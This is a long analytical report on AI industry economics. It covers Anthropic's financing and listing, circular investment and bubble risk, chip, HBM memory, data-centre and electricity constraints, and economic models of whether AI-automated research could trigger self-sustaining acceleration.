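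### Investors, lenders and suppliers

Anthropic has paid for much of its growth so far out of its own revenue. Tully calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company took in about $3.5 billion more cash than it spent on operations and capital expenditure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion from investors over its lifetime and still held $131 billion. Most of the money it raised is therefore available for future spending.

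Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion by listing on the stock market, where it sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls this a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, but SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion because its banks used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports a further $26 billion from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing power.

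Debt pays for many of the chips Anthropic rents. In one arrangement, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, backs the debt, so the lenders could turn to Broadcom if Anthropic stopped paying rent. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another of $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times.

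The guarantee matters because lenders may not consider Anthropic very safe on its own. Digitec reports that the investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to rate Anthropic BB+, just below the level that many cautious investors require. With Broadcom's support, Anthropic can use far more borrowed money than its own credit might allow. Broadcom gets a large sale, but if demand collapsed, it would lose as both chip seller and guarantor.

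The companies that own most of the data centres are also running short of spare cash. Google, Meta and Amazon together now spend more cash than their businesses generate. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that in late October Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion, and SpaceX signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion.

Alphabet still plans to spend more in 2027, and Oracle doesn't expect to cut back until its 2029 financial year. Under its contracts, Anthropic would pay its suppliers about $105 billion a year, roughly a seventh of the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Those four companies would need demand from other customers, including their own advertising and software businesses, to justify most of the construction.

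Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and critics call such arrangements circular because some of the money comes back as payment for computing power. Suppose Google invests $1 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends it on Google's cloud service. Google records $1 billion of sales and owns a larger share of Anthropic, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If many companies did this, the industry's revenue would overstate how much people want AI.

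Based on the published figures, this explanation can only be partial. Amazon and Google have invested about $41 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $35 billion more if certain conditions are met. Anthropic has committed to spending about $231 billion on renting computing power from them. Even if they invest the full amount, it would cover only about a third of that spending, and the rest must come from other investors or customers.

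Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. All three offer competing AI models and can see Anthropic's prices. Because they can charge Anthropic for chips and take a fee from its sales, they can profit even if their own models lose customers to Claude. This gives them a reason to keep building data centres that a competitor rents.

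### Spending to keep up with rivals

Competition can make a company spend more than it would alone. Suppose two developers compete for customers who spend $100 billion a year, and each developer's share of that spending matches its share of the two companies' compute. If each spends $25 billion on compute, each receives $50 billion and keeps $25 billion.

If both halved their spending, they would still divide the market equally, and each would keep $37.5 billion. But either could then go back to spending $25 billion, win two thirds of the customers and keep about $42 billion, while the other would keep about $21 billion. Neither can therefore safely cut its spending alone, even though both would gain from cutting together.

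In this example, total sales stay at $100 billion however much compute the companies buy, so $k$ is zero for the industry. But $k$ is 0.5 for each company when they spend equally, because extra compute takes customers from its rival. A company can therefore be right that buying more chips would raise its revenue, even when its revenue wouldn't rise if every company did the same.

Real developers probably enlarge the market as well as compete for it, since better models can do work that earlier ones couldn't. The prospectus gives some evidence of the competitive pressure. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in November that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Developers would then need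 research compute to stay in business, as well as to develop the next model.

Companies have a legal reason to list every serious threat in a prospectus, so a warning about losing to rivals doesn't prove that managers consider it likely. Still, Anthropic's public position fits the example with two developers. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, recalls that in September, two months before the listing, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from accepting outside evaluators, Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

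### The dispute over a bubble

People who think the industry is building too much can point to the mismatch between Anthropic's own contracts and its customers' contracts. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has offered lower prices to try to get more of them to sign long contracts.

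A few large customers could also make a big difference to Anthropic's revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. These probably include rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers, so some of the demand for Claude may come from companies trying to replace it.

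Growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Hindustan Times reports that Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected Anthropic to return to losses after only another quarter or two of profit. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor quoted by Moran, thinks markets may be moving from investing in "compute at any cost" to judging companies by what their compute produces. He sees recent falls in the shares of chip and infrastructure companies as a sign of this change, but is optimistic about Anthropic itself.

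The best evidence on the other side is that Anthropic couldn't get enough computing power. It says in the prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Companies often make claims like this to investors, but Anthropic's third-quarter accounts support this one. They show that it spent $5 billion at short notice on more expensive chips, which it would have had no reason to do if it had idle ones.

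Its existing customers have also been using much more. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900. Many of these customers could have left at any time, but so far they have mostly chosen to stay.

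This is strong evidence of a shortage in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028, when many of the chips now on order will be running. Every developer facing today's shortage has a reason to order more capacity. If several of them expect to win the same customers, their combined orders can exceed any realistic forecast of total demand, even if each company's own forecast looks reasonable. The high price of short-term compute would then fall just as payments on the long contracts started to come due.

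The evidence that demand is high now is stronger than the evidence that a bubble has already formed. Whether one forms later depends largely on whether revenue keeps growing at about its recent rate for another year or two. Anthropic's accounts aren't enough to answer that for the industry, because the company has grown unusually fast. A company with similar contracts and slower growth would be in much more danger.

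A collapse in demand would hurt companies more than it would reduce the world's computing power. A developer that has to pay for its chips anyway gains from serving any customer who covers electricity and other running costs, so prices would probably fall sharply. Lenders and shareholders would lose money, and suppliers might cancel unfinished data centres. The chips already installed would keep working, and their eventual owners could rent them out cheaply to researchers and surviving developers.

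## How fast chips, memory and electricity can be supplied

Even a developer with plenty of money has to wait for other companies to make the chips, build the data centers and supply the electricity. The compute sold in a year equals what buyers spend on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys.

### Spending and cheaper computation

Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these give

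$$1.7 \times 1.3 \approx 2.2$$

so buyers should have installed about 2.2 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of the actual increase is 2.7 times.

The calculation falls short because 30% is a long-run average and 2025 was an unusual year. Epoch AI later analysed 24 kinds of chip and found that the performance bought by the average dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

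Replacing 30% with 91% gives 1.7 × 1.91, or about 3.2, which is now too high. Capital expenditure also pays for buildings and other equipment, and Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that spending on chips alone rose by about 63% after inflation. Using that figure lowers the result only to 3.1. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how Epoch AI measures performance. Its H100-equivalents count operations on 8-bit numbers, while the price analysis multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, which can favour chips designed for even shorter numbers.

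The world's total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year had been sold during it. If spending had then stayed flat while performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, buyers would have added about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 30 million in 2027. The stock would still have doubled in 2026 and grown by about 75% in 2027.

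Actual sales have grown faster than that. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Shipments from Broadcom, another large supplier, were still accelerating in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

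OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. Its president has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute, theirs can grow fourfold a year only if the world total does too. With chips that provide 49% more compute per dollar each year, that would require total spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from Epoch AI's rough guess of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029.

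### Where the improvement in chips comes from

Chips have become much more expensive, but their performance has risen faster than their price. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* compares Nvidia's P100, which cost $5,700 in 2016, with the H100, which cost $34,000 in 2022. The H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. Engineers achieved gains like this by fitting more transistors onto each chip, designing circuits specially for AI and using less precise numbers.

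Halving the bits used to store each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and going from 32 to 4 makes a chip about eight times as fast. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go further, so one of the easier sources of improvement has nearly run out.

Buyers can also get more compute per dollar by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. Google's self-designed TPU v6e provides about two and a half times the average performance per dollar of chips bought in late 2025, partly because Google pays only its manufacturing partner's price. An outside customer would probably pay more. Switching to such chips saves money once, whereas better transistors can keep lowering costs for years.

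Arithmetic speed matters less if a chip has to wait for data. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory to write each token, and a large model is spread over many chips that must exchange results. Faster memory and faster links between chips can therefore increase output even if the peak number of operations stays the same. Epoch AI's new index of inference performance, which takes memory and communication into account, suggests that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Other researchers haven't had time to test the index much, but it suggests that H100-equivalents understate how quickly the supply of useful work is growing.

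### Energy efficiency

An H100 draws 700 watts and, at peak speed, performs about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year, but its overview also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% a year. In one of its examples, the B200 of 2024 performs three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32% a year.

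Data on the largest data centres provide another check on how fast compute per watt is improving. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. At these rates, compute grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so compute per watt must have risen by about 43% a year. An estimate of 30–40% a year therefore looks reasonable, though recent progress seems to be near the top of that range or slightly above it.

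If new compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 30–40%, the power needed for each year's new chips still grows by 80–90%. Epoch AI finds that the power draw of the equipment bought per dollar of chip spending has stayed roughly constant, because cost and efficiency have improved at similar rates, so demand for electricity rises with spending.

### Making the chips

How long it takes to get more compute depends on how much a company wants. An Epoch AI essay gives rough estimates for projects of different sizes.

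| What the buyer has to wait for | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
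| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. It produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About 8 weeks later, it joins the die to stacks of memory, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of any one of dies, memory or packaging delays the finished chip.

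In 2025, the supply of AI chips was limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not by logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Makers of phones and computers use most of the other advanced dies, so AI companies could get more by outbidding them, without waiting for a new factory.

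That slack could disappear within a few years. In 2024 Epoch AI expected production of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which dies are cut, to grow by 5–20% a year. If production grew by 20% a year and AI companies' needs grew by 60%, their share of production would rise from 12% to about half in five years. If their needs instead doubled every year, they would use over 90% after four years. Nvidia's move to a newer manufacturing process for Rubin will also make it compete more directly with other buyers.

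TSMC's managers said in October 2026 that demand for AI chips was still far above what they could supply (Exame, *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA*, 2026). UDN reports that TSMC expects to more than double its capacity for its most advanced production process in 2027. It will also build another factory in Taiwan for the process one generation older, but that factory won't start mass production until the first half of 2028. A second factory in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule.

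TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会*, but it kept its 2026 capital expenditure plan at $60–64 billion. Chipmakers are cautious, according to Fortune (2026), because a factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and its owner bears the cost if demand collapses before it opens.

TSMC has expanded packaging much faster, from roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when four chip designers were using nearly all the capacity. By the end of 2025 they were using about 80–85% of it, and memory had become the main limit.

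### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the logic die so that data moves very quickly between the two. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Newer AI chips need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200.

Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, just before new American export controls closed off the Chinese market. By the second half of 2025, the four American chip designers were using nearly all the world's HBM supply, even though the controls should have left more for buyers outside China. The four companies spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

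In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to continue through 2027, but manufacturers have since given later dates. CNews's *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has sold all the current-generation HBM it plans to make in 2027, and that the company expects the shortage to get worse that year and continue into 2028. According to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026), SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030.

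Memory companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers sign longer contracts and accept higher prices. But market data also point to severe scarcity. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price per unit must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier, although part of that increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive products.

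Manufacturers can make more HBM by converting production lines from ordinary memory, but this leaves less memory for phones and computers. Samsung expects worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026. It also warns that the next generations of HBM will use larger chips with more layers of wiring, so each one will take more work to make.

New memory factories will take years to build. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that a new $13 billion SK Hynix plant won't open until 2030. Long-term contracts already cover more than half of the company's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and equipment. Such funding would reduce the risk that makes memory companies cautious, but construction would still take time.

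Scarcity has also raised the price of using existing chips. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) had risen by about 30% since January. Better chips lower the cost of producing compute, but while supply is short, chip owners can keep much of the benefit by charging higher rents.

### Building data centres

Data centre construction has kept up surprisingly well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a one-gigawatt data centre at about two years. xAI built the first phase of Colossus, its Memphis data centre, in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes one to two years.

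By November 2026, its successor, Colossus 2, had a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the largest of any known site. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. An earlier Epoch AI essay had not expected Hyperion until late 2029 or 2030, so at least this project seems to be ahead of that forecast. If no larger site opens before Hyperion, the capacity of the largest known site will take about 11 months to double, compared with seven months recently.

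Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had cost $35 billion at the point when it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. That is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and supporting equipment.

A completed building can still be partly empty because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are delivered, which is before buyers have installed them. Installation time at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. Installation is therefore a minor delay compared with making the chips, unless the site has no electricity.

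### Electricity and the grid

A data centre needs about twice as much power as its chips alone, because it also has to run and cool the rest of the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had tens of gigawatts of electrical capacity in late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

Building power stations costs much less than buying the chips they would power. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated the cost of powering an H100, which requires about 1,700 watts once the rest of the data centre is included. A large enough share of a gas power station would cost $1,500 to $4,000 to build, depending on whether the station captured its carbon emissions, and running that share would cost about another $2,000. The total is at most about 20% of the chip's $30,000 price.

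Epoch AI expected this share to reach 40% by 2030 because it thought chips would become cheaper more quickly than they became more efficient. Its later finding that the two rates are similar suggests a smaller increase. Even at 40%, a company that could earn a good return on its chips would often be willing to pay.

Getting electricity to the right place takes longer. Gas and solar plants can take under two years to build, but in 2024 new power plants in the United States were waiting about five years on average to connect to the grid. Transmission lines typically took about ten years, and a new transformer could take up to two years to arrive. Developers therefore need to start planning for electricity years before their chips arrive.

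Some companies try to avoid the wait by generating electricity on site or buying it directly from a nearby power station. This can provoke opposition from other users of the grid. When Amazon sought to buy 960 megawatts instead of 300 from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data centre, two utilities objected that the company would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

Objections can also delay the infrastructure a data centre depends on. Proposed transmission lines often face political opposition, and the head of NextEra, a large American utility, has said gas pipelines could be an obstacle. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Epoch AI expected them to matter less in the political climate of 2025, but a change in that climate could slow projects that already have funding and chips.

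Companies can depend less on any one site by spreading a training run over several. Each site processes part of the data, then exchanges its corrections to the model with the others. Epoch AI calculated that spreading a run across the United States, over a network with 11,000 kilometres of cable, would add only about a tenth of a second to each update. The connections would have to be very fast, but they would cost little compared with the chips. Google DeepMind has already trained models across multiple sites.

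So far, electricity seems to have limited the world's AI compute less than memory has. It may still affect where companies can build data centers and how quickly they can start using new chips, especially if memory makers catch up with demand.

### Checking a forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI projected that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with electricity likely to be the first limit. Epoch AI was estimating what the industry could physically do, not whether anyone would pay for it. The table shows the largest training run that each resource would allow.

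| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chip production | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Delays within the computation | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training drew 27 megawatts. The projected run would need 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, the use of 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

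A later study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, reached a similar result, estimating that the largest training runs would draw 4–16 gigawatts by 2030. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, but power would grow more slowly because of better efficiency and longer runs. If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year while efficiency improves by 40% and training time increases by 15%, power grows about 2.8-fold. The study also found it plausible that AI data centres worldwide would need over 100 gigawatts in total, assuming about half of that would be in the United States. It didn't examine in detail whether anyone could supply this much power.

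The forecast was still plausible in late 2026. The largest training run with a published estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The 2030 projection is 400 times larger. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release, it would reach that level in early 2029, and at fourfold a year it would do so in late 2029. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, about the recent growth rate of new chip sales, it would get there in early 2032.

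Chip production has grown faster than the forecast required. Epoch AI calculated that one such run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that one company might have a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from their 2025 level, the total sold will pass 100 million during 2027. The forecast had allowed for chip production to grow by between 30% and 100% a year. Packaging capacity, which Epoch AI expected to limit production, grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and almost doubled again in 2025.

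Electricity supply is harder to predict. The largest sites each had about a gigawatt of power in late 2026. If the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 4 gigawatts by mid-2028 and 16 gigawatts in early 2030. A training run spread over several sites could use that much power sooner, provided its developer wasn't using most of the chips to serve customers.

### Longer waits for larger projects

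Epoch AI's essay on lead times gives a reason to expect growth in compute to slow before 2030. Investors don't know how much a far larger system would earn, so they are likely to expand in stages and check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. Each stage takes longer as projects grow, because a company that once only had to order chips now needs a new data centre, and later a new power station or chip factory. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

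Epoch AI uses the example of OpenAI, which then had at least $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035 to allow for longer lead times. One extra year per tenfold increase would add only about two years, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases. The five-year delay depends on waits that accumulate from one stage to the next.

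Companies can avoid some of that accumulation by ordering the next stage before they know how well the last one paid off. Anthropic's long contracts are an example, and OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026, well above the growth rate in the essay. Companies can also apply for permits before they have funding. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect on lead times could be half as large as it estimated.

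The argument is more persuasive for factories than for individual developers. A developer can sign a contract in a day, but the memory maker still has to build the plant. Orders placed in late 2026 can bring investment forward but can do little to increase the number of new factories producing chips before about 2029. Until then, most additional supply must come from projects already under construction, upgrades to existing factories, and production lines that now serve other customers.

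## When AI helps to produce the next AI: feedback loops and their limits

New factories can add little to the supply of chips before about 2029, but AI progress could still speed up if AI systems found better algorithms for existing chips. The leading developers already use AI throughout their research, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects some of their figures. AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

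Cunningham and colleagues list other measures. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share can't have been more than 1% at the start. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

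None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without finding improvements eight times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that companies publish different statistics, and that it is unclear which would help forecast an acceleration. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. In a METR test, agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence.

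### Ideas that get harder to find

Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. If $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $L$ is the amount of research labour, then

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which researchers add to efficiency. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $L^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate, unless the developer also doubles its researchers.

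Economists have found this pattern in fields from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. Progress could speed up with a fixed staff only if $\beta$ were negative, so that each discovery made the next one easier. Estimates for software and AI algorithms don't support a negative $\beta$ either.

The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the return to research. It is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if a developer permanently increases its research effort by 1%.

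### AI as one of the researchers

The next step is to let AI capability contribute to research. Better algorithms make a more capable model, which then helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop depends on two more quantities. Let $s$ be the gain in capability from better algorithms, and $u$ the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point of capability. A 1% rise in efficiency then changes the rate of progress by $(1-\beta) + \lambda u s$ per cent. When that is more than 1, the growth rate itself rises, which happens if

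$$r \times u \times s > 1$$

This is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even if the developer hires nobody and adds no chips.

Each of these quantities can fall as the loop runs. If AI can do most research tasks but still lacks the judgement to choose a promising direction, the need for human judgement will limit the pace. There may also be too little compute for experiments or for running the AI researchers. Shortages of data or training compute could prevent better algorithms from producing more capable models. A loop can therefore stay above the threshold for a while and then drop back below it.

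### Putting numbers in

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return $r$ equal to 1. They set $s$ to 6.5, the number of points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The condition becomes $1 \times u \times 6.5 > 1$, so each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

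To see why this is the threshold, suppose a developer increases its research effort by 1%. Efficiency eventually rises by 1%, which adds 0.065 points of capability. If each point is worth 15% more research effort, those 0.065 points add about another 1%, matching the original increase.

The only available estimate of $u$ is very rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that fourfold gain came from 16 points, each point was worth

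$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%. The loop would then return 0.56% for every 1% put in. To meet the condition over those 16 points, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. The 0.56% leads to another 0.32%, then 0.18%, and so on, which adds up to about 2.3% including the initial 1%. If the outside inputs kept growing and these values stayed constant, algorithms would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without help from AI.

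### How far to trust the calibration

The 15% threshold depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table applies the same formula to estimates from earlier in this report, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | $r$ | $s$ | Threshold for $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×, as in the baseline | 1.0 | 6.5 | 15% |
| 10×, Epoch AI's estimate | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7% |
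| 2.1×, the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues | 0.7 | 6.5 | 23% |
| 6× with a lower slope, from Ho and colleagues | 1.6 | 4.5 | 14% |

With a tenfold yearly gain, a 9% return per point would already be enough. The last row stays close to the baseline because a lower slope also implies faster algorithmic progress, and the two changes offset each other.

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. The leading developers' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of chips about 3.3-fold, but nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort has recently grown much more than threefold a year. Unless algorithms have also improved faster, this faster growth would lower $r$ and raise the threshold.

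The weakest number is the fourfold gain in productivity. It comes from Anthropic's staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It is also for Claude Mythos Preview, while they counted the 16 points using a different model. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean a productivity gain of only 2–4% per point.

Even if the fourfold figure for engineers is accurate, research effort wouldn't quadruple, because research also needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has that weight in research and AI multiplies only labour, a fourfold gain raises total effort by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. Each point would then be worth about 3%.

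However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points made research only 20% more productive, the last eight would have to have multiplied productivity by a further 3.3, or about 15% per point, which is almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect $u$ to be rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

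They also suggest estimating $u$ from budgets. If a company spends its money efficiently, $u$ equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that describes how well greater capability substitutes for more copies. A 2023 study implies a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. With a factor in that range, a company would have to spend between half and nearly all of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No company publishes that share, and the factor may have changed since 2023.

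These estimates mostly put the loop below the threshold, though the newest models may be close to it. Chan and colleagues also write that recent systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite the same calibration, so their finding isn't independent.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar condition from a different model, in which an improvement helps research only after developers have built it into a new system. A fast rise in benchmark scores wouldn't show whether the loop has passed the threshold, because more staff or chips can produce rapid progress while the loop stays weak, and a loop that has just passed the threshold can look like ordinary progress at first. Development time also limits the speed of growth. If each cycle multiplies an improvement by 1.5 and takes six months, the improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold a year,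 however much compute the researchers have.

### Experiments need chips

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese developers and for the OLMo 3 family of models. A million AI systems working as researchers might have plenty of ideas but still have to wait for chips to test them.

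Whether that would stop an acceleration depends on how well research labour can replace experimental compute. More careful researchers might choose better experiments and need fewer, but some ideas may need a large test however good the researcher. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Here, it is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per worker when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If $\sigma$ is above 1, unlimited labour can make up for limited compute, but if it is below 1, adding labour without more compute eventually achieves almost nothing.

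In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From this pattern they estimated a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

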